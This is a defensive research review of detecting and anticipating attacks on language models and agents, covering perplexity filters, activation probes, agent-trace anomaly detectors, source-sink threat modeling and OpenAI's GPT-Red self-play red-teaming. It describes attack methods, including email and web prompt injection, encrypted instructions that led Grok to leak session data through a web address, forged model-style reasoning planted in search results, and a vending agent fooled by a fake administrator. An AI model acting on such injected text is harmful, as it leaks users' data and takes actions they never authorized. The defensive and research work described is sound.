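In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on five small open-weight models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plainly harmful requests, so readable text counted as normal even if it was harmful. The filter caught at least 99% of the GCG attacks on every model. But it also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in short windows, and Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to lose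 one in ten harmless requests.

Perplexity is much less useful against attacks that people can read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces gibberish, but poorly against one that writes normal sentences. It also warns that code, web addresses and math could set off false alarms because they naturally have high perplexity.

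*Beyond AUROC* tested a perplexity filter on twelve families of jailbreaks, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. The filter caught an average of 12% to 25% of the attacks, depending on the model. But it caught every example of SAA, another attack that adds an optimized string, on three of the four models. A perplexity filter is in effect a broad signature for gibberish, and may be worth keeping for that purpose.

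### Unusual activity inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Defenders hope to use activations to detect harmful intent even when the wording hides it.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called MTK that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It stores the activations of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. At every layer, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their similarity to a new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak tends to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector that has learned the usual pattern from harmless prompts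 flags any prompt that departs from it.

MTK is built without examples of jailbreaks, so its results are more relevant to unseen attacks than those of most filters. On one model, it caught 95% of GCG attacks and flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

*Beyond AUROC* set MTK's threshold with 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. The detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model, instead of 5%. Resetting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms but greatly reduced detection. On Llama 2, the average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 97% to 57%. With false alarms limited to 1%, MTK caught between 13% and 37% of attacks on average, and none of the four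 detectors that used internal signals did better than 42%.

Averages also hide sudden changes. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of SAA attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. Adding SAA-like examples to the stored harmful prompts raised detection of SAA on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change made the detector worse at catching SAA and cut detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%. A developer who updates a detector after each new attack should therefore retest it on the old ones.

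Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied the related problem of whether a model's activations reveal that it has started to work in an unusual way. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They then trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers and tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names.

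No detector worked across all models and tasks. For one of the two models, the average AUC on non-arithmetic tasks was always below 0.8 and often close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. An earlier version of the test used only two names and was mostly easier, apparently because the detectors could recognize the names. The experiment is a fair test of whether a detector can notice something the first time it happens, although the faulty rules were not attacks.

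### What an agent does

An agent leaves a record of its tool calls, much as sendmail left a record of its system calls. If the agent does only a few kinds of task, its normal behavior might be as easy to learn as sendmail's.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests anomaly detection on two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles a company's purchase requests. The detector learns the usual order of tool calls from normal records. A language model then turns details from those records into readable rules, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopedics. The detector raises an alert when a new record breaks the usual order or one of the rules.

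With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the detector caught 96% of abnormal records at the clinic and 93% in purchasing. The paper's precision figures imply false positive rates of about 3% and 7%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the detector in a red-teaming exercise on a technology company's agent, which searches for software flaws. The detector caught 132 of 140 altered sequences of steps. In one attack, a file planted in a public code repository made the agent write its report before running a check that should have come first. Liu and colleagues say this attack contained no obviously malicious text, which makes it somewhat like Rehberger's attack on Claude Code. However, the testers deliberately altered the order or content of the agent's steps, which is exactly what the detector checks. The paper also gives no false positive rate for the exercise.

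Agents with more varied work are harder to profile. *AgentSentry* (2026) tested the same detector on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The detector worked better when an attack conspicuously changed the sequence of tools, and most of the remaining failures involved steps that looked like valid tool use. Legitimate work also includes rare branches and optional steps, which an anomaly detector can easily mistake for an attack. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that standard anomaly detection methods were ineffective when applied to off-the-shelf numerical summaries of an agent's plans.

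For detecting attacks on agents, the content of tool calls seems to matter more than their pattern. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on labeled attacks and tested them on tasks absent from training. The AUC was 0.64 with only outward details, such as tool names and response lengths, and 0.89 with the text of the calls and responses. Zavrak explains that these attacks mostly change the content of the calls, not their structure, so a comparison with network flow records doesn't hold.

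When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the score from outward details alone rose to 0.90, because the classifier could memorize the tasks. Even the 0.89 may be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the model.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest false positive rate for a detector of this kind, below 1% on three public benchmarks. The detector represents each job as a graph of steps and the links between them. It sorts normal jobs into several typical patterns, because research and coding agents normally behave differently, and flags any job that is far from every pattern.

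Skynet learns only from normal jobs, but it creates artificial bad examples from them by breaking rules that known attacks tend to break. It may therefore do worse on an attack that breaks none of those rules. The normal training jobs also came from a different collection than the attacks, so the detector might benefit from differences between the collections, as Fomin's classifiers did.

### Classifiers trained on misuse

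A developer can instead train a classifier on labeled examples of misuse and hope that it recognizes new ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, left one type of jailbreak out of training at a time and caught between 92% and 100% of the missing type. The classifier did worst on appeals to the model's ethics, which had the least in common with the other types. Another classifier had sorted most of the jailbreaks into types, with an accuracy of only a little over 80%, so some examples of each "missing" type probably remained in the training data and the true rates may be lower. The paper gives no false positive rate for these tests.

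Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of classifiers for a real product. It describes probes meant to detect requests for help with hacking. Like Fomin's, these probes read activations the model has already computed, so they need very little extra compute.

The main problem was long prompts, which can run to a million tokens. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence among thousands of lines of code hardly changes the average. Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead designed a probe that scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, and trained it only on shorter prompts. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and judged it directly.

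| Test | In the probes' training? | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
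| Attacks over several messages missed | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised with published jailbreaks missed | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI model missed | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe handled long prompts and published jailbreaks very well, although it had not trained on either. It missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and 26% of conversations that start innocently and gradually become malicious, even though it had trained on such conversations. Whether the probe had trained on a kind of attack was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would perform.

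All the attacks in these tests were requests for help with hacking. The results show that a probe can recognize such requests even when they are disguised in unfamiliar ways, but the tests didn't measure how it would handle a new kind of misuse. Determined attackers have defeated detectors like these, and Kramár and colleagues say their own improvements do little against attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless put such probes into Gemini, where they can at least stop less persistent users.

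### A hundred million requests a day

Consider a hypothetical chatbot that receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are new attacks. The base rate is one in a million. If a detector catches 80% of the attacks, Axelsson's use of Bayes' rule gives these results:

| False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | about 1,000,000 | 0.008% |
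| 0.1% | 80 | about 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |

The window probe falsely flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests, which would mean 700,000 false alarms a day for this service. Even a rate of 0.001% would produce about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

Most published tests are too small to show that a detector has reached a rate that low. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, AdvGuard raised no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless prompts in each test. By the 3/*n* rule, zero false alarms in 1,000 prompts supports only a rate below 0.3%, which could still mean 300,000 false alarms a day. To support a rate below 0.001%, a developer would need to test about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

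A second check can remove many false alarms. If a language model reviews every alert from a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate, and confirms 90% of the real attacks but only 1% of the false alarms, 72 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain. The model has to review only about a thousandth of the traffic, but it can't catch the 20 attacks that the detector missed.

The second detector may confirm more than 1% of false alarms. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a Llama model that read computer security logs caught 45 of 51 anomalies, compared with 16 for the monitoring tool Wazuh, but it also flagged 2 of 24 normal cases. At that rate of about 8%, more than 8,000 false alarms a day would remain. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to over 25%, because the test included only 24 normal cases. Normal prompts that set off the first detector may also be more likely than average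 to set off the second.

Kramár and colleagues use a second check differently. Their probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the hypothetical service, that would be 8 million requests a day. The second check can also catch attacks the probe would have narrowly missed. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, although the margins of error were wide.

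Grouping alerts by account can help even more if attackers keep trying. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 10 million users who send ten each, and the 100 attacks come from five accounts that send 20 each. If the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the operator could investigate only accounts with at least three alerts in a day. That would almost certainly include all five attackers and, if false alarms were spread randomly, only about one innocent user.

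But false alarms are unlikely to be spread randomly across users. A security researcher may trigger the detector with nearly every request, and if one user in 10,000 does this, the operator has 1,000 innocent accounts to investigate. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts, and grouping alerts by account doesn't help against an attack that succeeds on the first try. Still, the arithmetic supports a 2023 suggestion by Jain and colleagues that perplexity alerts might be more useful for identifying malicious users than for blocking individual prompts.

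### Do the old objections still hold?

Sommer and Paxson objected that normal traffic is too varied to learn. Their objection is probably even stronger for chatbots, whose users write in many languages, paste in code and invent odd games. MTK raised false alarms on real users' prompts, as one would expect if a few hundred tidy examples are a poor sample of how people actually write.

Their complaint that alerts come without explanations is weaker now, because a language model can read a flagged request and describe what looks wrong. The model may first need information about what is normal. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggle to tell abnormal records of agents' work from normal ones. In the clinic test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 caught 78% of the abnormal records on its own and 96% when given the learned order and rules, while its false positive rate fell from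 about 5% to 3%.

The objection about variety is weakest for narrow agents like the one at the clinic, which usually makes about five tool calls per patient. But a language model chooses those calls, and a new model might do the same job in a different order. The operator would then have to relearn the profile after each upgrade.

Narrow agents also tend to handle fewer requests, which makes a mediocre false positive rate more tolerable. At a clinic with 200 patients a day, a 3% rate would mean six false alarms a day, few enough for someone to check each one. But if a real attack came only once a year, that person would see about 2,000 false alarms for each real one.

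## How can a threat model include attack classes that nobody has published?

A threat model can include unpublished attack classes if its author starts from the system instead of a list of known attacks. The author identifies where an outsider can get something into the system and what damage the system could then do, without having to guess how an attack will work. This approach would probably have pointed to two of three major attack classes from 2023 to 2026 in advance, although hindsight makes it easy to judge a forecast too generously.

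### What the catalogs contain

The obvious way to begin is with a catalog of known attacks, such as ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI and is run by MITRE, the nonprofit behind the similar ATT&CK catalog. In September 2025, ATLAS contained 66 techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Each technique has a rating for the strength of the evidence behind it, and "feasible" means it has worked in a research setting. ATLAS therefore includes attacks that no criminal has tried, but only after someone has demonstrated them.

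MITRE updated ATLAS in only three months of 2024, with a gap from March to October. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

NIST's catalog changes more slowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its development, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It draws on a literature review and conversations with experts, and presents its terminology as a starting point. NIST plans to update the catalog every year, but the first edition came out in January 2024 and the second in March 2025, and NIST's website showed no third edition in early December 2026.

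The software security nonprofit OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released its latest edition in August, after checking a ranking by experts against thousands of real incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if experts had overrated a widely discussed attack. Incident counts also leave out any class of attack that nobody has published.

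"Excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third, means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs. It is an unusual entry because it describes a weakness in a system's design, so it matters just as much for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Catalogs give teams shared names for attacks and keep them from forgetting old attacks, which attackers often reuse. They also help investigators. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) studied threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous supervision. The team found "chokepoints", or techniques that attackers rely on, by matching attack patterns to techniques in the ATLAS catalog.

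### Starting from the system

A team can examine its system and work out which attacks it would allow, rather than start from a catalog of known attacks. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) argues that this also saves effort. A team that works from a catalog has to re-examine its system for every new attack to see whether each step would succeed. A team that has already recorded what an attacker could read or change in each part of the system can check the new attack against those records.

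To make the records, the team lists the assets worth protecting and traces what data each part of the system passes to the others. It also marks the *trust boundaries*, the points where something from a less trusted source enters a part with more authority. In the company email assistant, one boundary lies between the incoming mail, which anyone can write, and the model, which can send messages in the employee's name. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also recommends this approach and warns against relying on the simplified system in the design documents, because AI systems often fail in the gaps between components.

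STRIDE, a checklist that two Microsoft engineers introduced in 1999, can guide the search. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A stranger could pose as the employee's boss (spoofing), change the assistant's stored notes (tampering), obtain private mail (information disclosure), or send so many messages that the assistant exhausts its budget (denial of service). If the logs don't record which email led to an action, the sender can deny having caused it (repudiation). Prompt injection fits under elevation of privilege, because someone who could only send mail to the employee gains the power to send mail as the employee.

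An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine criticizes STRIDE for assuming deterministic software, while a language model may respond differently to the same input. This variation makes it harder to prove that a fix works, but it matters less for listing threats, since a team can include tampering without knowing how often it would succeed. A bigger problem is that STRIDE's six categories are so broad that users must work out most of the specific attacks themselves.

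An *attack tree*, a method that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularized in 1999, works backward from the attacker's goal. Here is a small one for the email assistant:

```
Goal: private mail reaches an address the user did not choose

1. The attacker logs in to the mailbox
2. The assistant sends the mail
     2a. The attacker's text reaches the model, AND
     2b. the model acts on it, AND
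     2c. the send function accepts the address
3. A program that the assistant runs sends the mail
     3a. The attacker's file reaches the computer, AND
     3b. the program loads it, AND
     3c. the program can reach both the mailbox and the internet
```

To succeed, the attacker must complete every step in any one of the numbered branches. If the send function rejects addresses that the user didn't choose, branch 2 fails no matter how the attacker fooled the model, so this defense also works against unpublished tricks. But a team can't tell from the tree that a branch is missing. A team that thought only about injected instructions would have left out branch 3, which is Rehberger's attack on Claude Code adapted to email.

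Microsoft's red team also works backward from the harm an attack could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this because it is more likely than starting from attack strategies to produce findings that matter in practice.

### Pairing inputs with powers

A more mechanical search can make missing branches less likely. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an established method called source-sink analysis. The attacker needs a source, meaning some way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Any attack that goes through the parts on the team's lists must use at least one pair of them. A team can turn this into a procedure:

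1. List every input that an outsider can write to, including those an outsider reaches only indirectly, such as stored notes. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also count the descriptions that explain a tool to the model, which an attacker may be able to change.
2. List every power the system has, meaning anything it can send, change or run. Include minor ones, such as loading an image from an outside server, since the request for the image can carry data out.
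3. Take each pair and assume that the attacker has written the input and that the model does whatever the attacker wants. Ask what the power could then do. Next, assume that the model behaves perfectly, and ask whether any ordinary program also reads the input.
4. Write down the outcome that must never occur, in terms that someone could check in a log.
5. Rank the pairs by harm and by reach, meaning how many people one attack could affect and for how long.

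A threat model can cover unpublished attacks by assuming that the model obeys the attacker. The team then doesn't need to know whether the attacker will use flattery, encryption or a technique nobody has invented yet, because the damage depends on what the model has the power to do. The question about ordinary programs is meant to cover attacks like Rehberger's, in which the model never follows a malicious instruction.

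Microsoft advises against the usual method of ranking risks by multiplying harm by likelihood, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may still happen thousands of times a day in a large service. The multiplication would still work if the team used the expected number of failures per day. But nobody knows the likelihood of an attack that nobody has seen, so harm and reach are better guides for ranking unpublished attacks.

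### Twelve pairs for an email assistant

Suppose the email assistant can now read web pages, run code and keep notes between sessions. Its four untrusted inputs are email, web pages, the output of code it runs, and its stored memory. Its three powers are sending mail, running code and writing to memory. The table gives one possible harm for each of the twelve pairs of input and power. "Published" means someone has published an attack on that pair, counting any message or web request that leaves the system as sending mail. "Related" means a published attack comes close. The other pairs may have published attacks too, since ruling that out would take a separate search for each one.

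| Untrusted input | Send mail | Run code | Write to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Private messages go to a stranger (published) | A script loads a file hidden in an attachment (related) | A supplier's false bank details become a stored fact |
| Web page | Details from the conversation go to the page's owner (published) | A page supplies code that the assistant runs (published) | A page plants a lasting preference for one seller |
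| Code output | Text printed by a program picks the recipient (published) | An error message recommends a harmful "fix" | A program's output becomes a trusted note |
| Stored memory | An old note copies an outsider into new emails (related) | An old note adds a step to every script (related) | A note restores itself after the user deletes it |

For the first pair, OpenAI gives an example that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email about a company restructuring claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. Slides from UT Austin mention another case, EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot leak files.

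Attacks that end in running code have also been published. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a prompt injection to generate a script that called internal functions, then ran it to extract private user data. Microsoft has since published research on flaws in agent software that let a prompt injection run code on the computer. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes encoded instructions that lie dormant in a model's memory across several sessions before triggering unauthorized actions. The table lists this attack as related because it involves unauthorized actions in general, not mail or scripts in particular.

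### Chains, and the attack of August 2026

Some of the twelve pairs can be chained, because two of the three powers produce inputs. Running code produces code output, and writing to memory produces stored memory. An outsider can write directly only to email and web pages, and each can lead to any of the three powers, which gives six one-step routes. A two-step route starts from email or a web page, uses one of the two powers that produce inputs, and ends with any of the three powers. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 two-step routes and 18 routes in total, and longer chains are possible.

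In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published an attack called cryptographic context injection, which used one of these two-step routes. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* describes how it worked on xAI's chatbot Grok. A web page contained encrypted text and an instruction to decrypt it by running code. If a user asked Grok to analyze the page, Grok ran the code and followed the decrypted instructions to put private details from the session into a web address. Grok then opened the address without asking the user, which sent the details to the attacker. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the decrypted instructions presented the user's data as a decryption key.

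Filters missed the attack because they classify text without running it, and the encrypted text looked meaningless. Adversa also believes that the model trusted the instructions more because they came out of its own code environment. In the table, the attack goes from web page to running code, then from code output to sending.

A version of the attack that users can run as a jailbreak got Google's Gemini to produce restricted content and encrypt it, so output filters couldn't read it either. The jailbreak had become less successful by August, and the researchers don't know why.

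The encryption alone would make this only a new technique, since it is a stronger form of the encodings that attackers have used for years. The route makes it a new class, distinct from instructions written in a page as text, because the harmful instruction doesn't exist until after the filter has checked the page. Someone who defines the class as "web content that a model obeys" could reasonably disagree.

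Adversa told xAI about the attack on June 3, tried twice more in August, and got no response. The attack wasn't public during those two months, so ATLAS's monthly releases could not have helped other developers. But a developer who had listed code output as an untrusted input could have tested for the attack at any time.

### Choosing two pairs to test

The assistant in the example reads outsiders' text, has access to private mail and can send messages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. The rule usefully supplements the table, which doesn't cover what data the assistant can access. An attacker who takes control of the send function through a web page can't leak much if the assistant has no access to private data.

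The pairs that end in sending mail are dangerous, but a team would test most of them anyway, because public suites and competitions include many similar attacks. Two of the unmarked pairs seem worth testing separately.

One is *email to memory*. Anyone can send an email, and a note planted in memory can affect every later session. By the time the note does harm, the original email may be weeks old. To test this, the team could send an email with a harmless false fact, such as a new phone number for a supplier, and have the user ask the assistant to summarize it. The user would then start a new session and ask the assistant to draft a message to that supplier.

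The team would have to define failure carefully, because the assistant is supposed to remember facts such as a meeting moving to Tuesday. A reasonable rule might be that a fact from an outsider's email must never determine a recipient, a phone number or a payment detail in a later session unless the user has confirmed it. The team should record separately whether the assistant stored the false number and whether it used it, because a stored number that wasn't used could still do harm later.

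The other is *code output to running code*. It could do the most damage, since a program can do many things that the assistant's other functions can't. It also closely resembles the attack on Grok but ends with a different power. The team could give the assistant an ordinary spreadsheet task whose script prints a suggestion to run a second command, which only creates an empty file. If the file appears, the assistant has failed the test.

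An email containing the same suggestion would be a useful control. If the assistant ignores the suggestion there but follows it in code output, that would support Adversa's explanation about trust. Good programmers often do what an error message recommends, such as installing a missing component, so following one isn't always a failure. The planted command should therefore be one that the task clearly doesn't need.

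### Would this have worked in the past?

New capabilities have repeatedly made new classes of attack possible, so evaluators can check whether the procedure would have identified past classes before anyone published them.

Indirect prompt injection became possible when developers connected language models to the web and other software. Check Point Research credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with an early systematic study of it, which showed how web pages and documents could subvert a model's tools. The procedure would have paired "web page" with every tool, and assuming that the model obeys whatever it reads would have made the danger obvious.

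But that assumption comes partly from experience with prompt injection. An analyst in early 2022 might have treated a web page as harmless data for the model to summarize, even though security specialists had known for decades about SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. By late 2022, analysts had another good reason to distrust the page, because people had shown that a user could override a chatbot's instructions by typing new ones. The procedure probably deserves credit for identifying this class of attack, though more if the analyst used it in late 2022 than a year earlier.

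In 2024, Anthropic described many-example jailbreaks, in which a user fills a long prompt with invented conversations where an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attack became practical once developers extended the maximum prompt from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands.

The procedure would have missed this attack. The attacker is the user, who could already write to the prompt, and the harm is a forbidden answer, which was already possible. An analyst could add "user's message" to the inputs and "answer" to the powers, but that pair covers every jailbreak and doesn't show that length matters. In step 1, analysts therefore also need to ask what each input can contain now that it couldn't at the last review. The general idea that new abilities often bring new weaknesses was already available.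 Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that models that follow instructions better may also be easier to jailbreak. The extra question would have led a team to test very long prompts, but not necessarily ones full of examples.

The August 2026 attack is the best case for the procedure because much of the analysis had already been published. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues warned that larger models can follow encoded instructions. In May 2025, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues listed tool call results among a model's inputs and the actions it requests among its outputs. A developer who combined these points could have asked what would happen if a tool returned decoded text.

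This evidence is less impressive than it looks, because a team that lists every pair is certain to have listed the one that attackers later use. The procedure is useful only if it gives a high rank to the pairs that attackers will use. The pairs in the attack on Grok would probably have ranked high, since they expose private data to anyone who can publish a web page, but that is a judgment made in hindsight.

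A fairer test would give engineers a description of a system from before an attack was public, without mentioning the attack, and check how high they rank the pair the attack used. Large language models would be poor substitutes for the engineers if their training data included reports of the attack. Developers could also date and store their rankings now, then compare them with the attacks that appear over the following year. They should count the highly ranked pairs for which no attack appeared as well as the successes, though attackers may not have tried those pairs.

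### Is this a list of movie plots?

In 2005 Schneier, who popularized attack trees, criticized American officials for preparing against "movie-plot threats", which are vivid, specific scenarios such as terrorists using crop dusters. Such scenarios are endless, and money spent defending against one is wasted if the attackers choose another. A team imagining unpublished attacks on an AI model could easily make the same mistake. It might spend a week on an attack hidden in a poem and never check who can write to the assistant's memory.

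A threat model can cover unpublished attacks if it describes routes and consequences rather than specific scenarios. An attacker might use a poem, a fake invoice or a message in Welsh, but all three attacks reach the assistant through incoming email and do harm by making it send mail. Stopping the assistant from writing to strangers works against all three, and against attacks nobody has thought of that use the same route. Schneier would probably agree, since he argued for spending on things like investigation and emergency response, which help whatever form an attack takes.

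This reply works well for twelve pairs, but real agents can have many more. An agent with 20 inputs and 30 tools has 600 pairs, not counting chains. A team can reduce the number by grouping inputs that the same people can write to and tools that have the same effect, such as sending data outside the company. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues similarly analyze eight broad types of asset instead of every component. However, grouping can hide a harmful difference between two tools.

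The objection is also right that time spent on hypothetical attacks is time not spent on known ones, and Microsoft's red team finds that basic techniques still work well. It therefore makes sense to run the known attacks first, because they take little effort to test and attackers already use them. Filling in a table of pairs may take an afternoon, while building a good test for one pair can take weeks. A team can fill in the table for every product, but should build tests only for the few pairs where one successful attack would do serious or widespread harm.

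The table also needs revising whenever the system changes. If the company lets its assistant pay invoices, the table gains four new pairs, one for each untrusted input, and some of the old pairs become more dangerous. A false bank detail in the assistant's memory could previously cost the company money only if a person made the payment, but now the assistant could pay a thief by itself. The team therefore has to rank the old pairs again before the feature goes live.

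## Can red teams find new kinds of attack before real attackers do?

Red teams often find attack techniques that are new to the defender, and automated red teams now find them in large numbers. There is much less evidence that red teams find new classes of attack, because whoever sets up the exercise usually decides in advance where the attack will go.

### How OpenAI trained an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model that it trained to attack other language models, mostly through prompt injection. The method is *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders train together, so that progress on either side gives the other harder practice. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, each round goes roughly like this:

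1. The training program picks a task, such as a web search, and one of the defending models to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender delete a folder or send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It has a limited number of tries before it must submit a final version.
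4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules, which earn GPT-Red nothing.
5. The program inserts the final attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise win every round by refusing to do anything.

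When GPT-Red attacks an agent, it can change only what an outsider might plausibly control. It can alter a single tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a few unimportant files, but not the files that hold the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. Sometimes it also sees the full record of the defender's work, which few real attackers would see.

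GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, which makes this the largest published safety training run.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics. Similarly, an attacker trained against an unchanging defender did well against that defender but worse against others. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, the attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses.

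### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers at attacking GPT-5.1, using scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition that CAISI helped analyze. GPT-5.5, with no special training and a single try, did about as well as the humans had. It did better when it could practice on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. This reverses the result from Nasr and colleagues, whose human contestants beat an automated search.

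GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine business that an AI agent runs in OpenAI's office. It was given a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. It then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and canceled another customer's order. The attack used false details to make a message look like it came from a trusted administrator. Con artists have long impersonated people in authority, so this is better evidence of GPT-Red's skill than of its originality.

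Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack it never considered. The comparison between GPT-Red and people couldn't have revealed this, because the competition had already set where the attack would be placed and what harm it should do. Both sides were competing only to write the best text for that place.

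### An attack that sounds like the model's own thoughts

The most novel attack GPT-Red found is probably text that imitates the defender's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. GPT-Red learned to plant text written in that style in places such as search results, and the defender then treated the attacker's conclusion as its own. Simpler attacks appeared early in training, and this one appeared later.

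OpenAI says the attack, which adds forged reasoning to an injected instruction, was new when GPT-Red found it, but other people found it independently. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested it on an agent summarizing a web page that contained an instruction to upload a secret file. On most of the models they tried, the plain instruction worked 0–2% of the time, and adding forged reasoning raised this to 56–70%.

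The quality of the argument hardly mattered. In a separate test with harmful requests, absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when Ye and colleagues kept the argument and stopped writing it in the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that models infer who wrote a text from its style. Developers label each part of the input with its source, such as the user or a tool, and a model should give text from a tool no authority. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to read from a model's activations which source the model assigns to a text. In one example, the probe gave text in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning, even when the labels marked it as coming from the user.

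Ordinary prompt injections seem to work the same way as forged reasoning. In 1,000 attempts to steal data from an agent, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most. If so, forged reasoning is a new technique in a known class, since it exploits the same weakness and reaches the model by the same route as a fake user instruction. It is still a serious discovery, because models that resisted the older technique did little to resist this one.

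The independent discoveries also suggest that a red team's lead over real attackers may be short. Contestants in the 2025 competition were using fake reasoning months before OpenAI published its account, and a criminal could have had the same idea.

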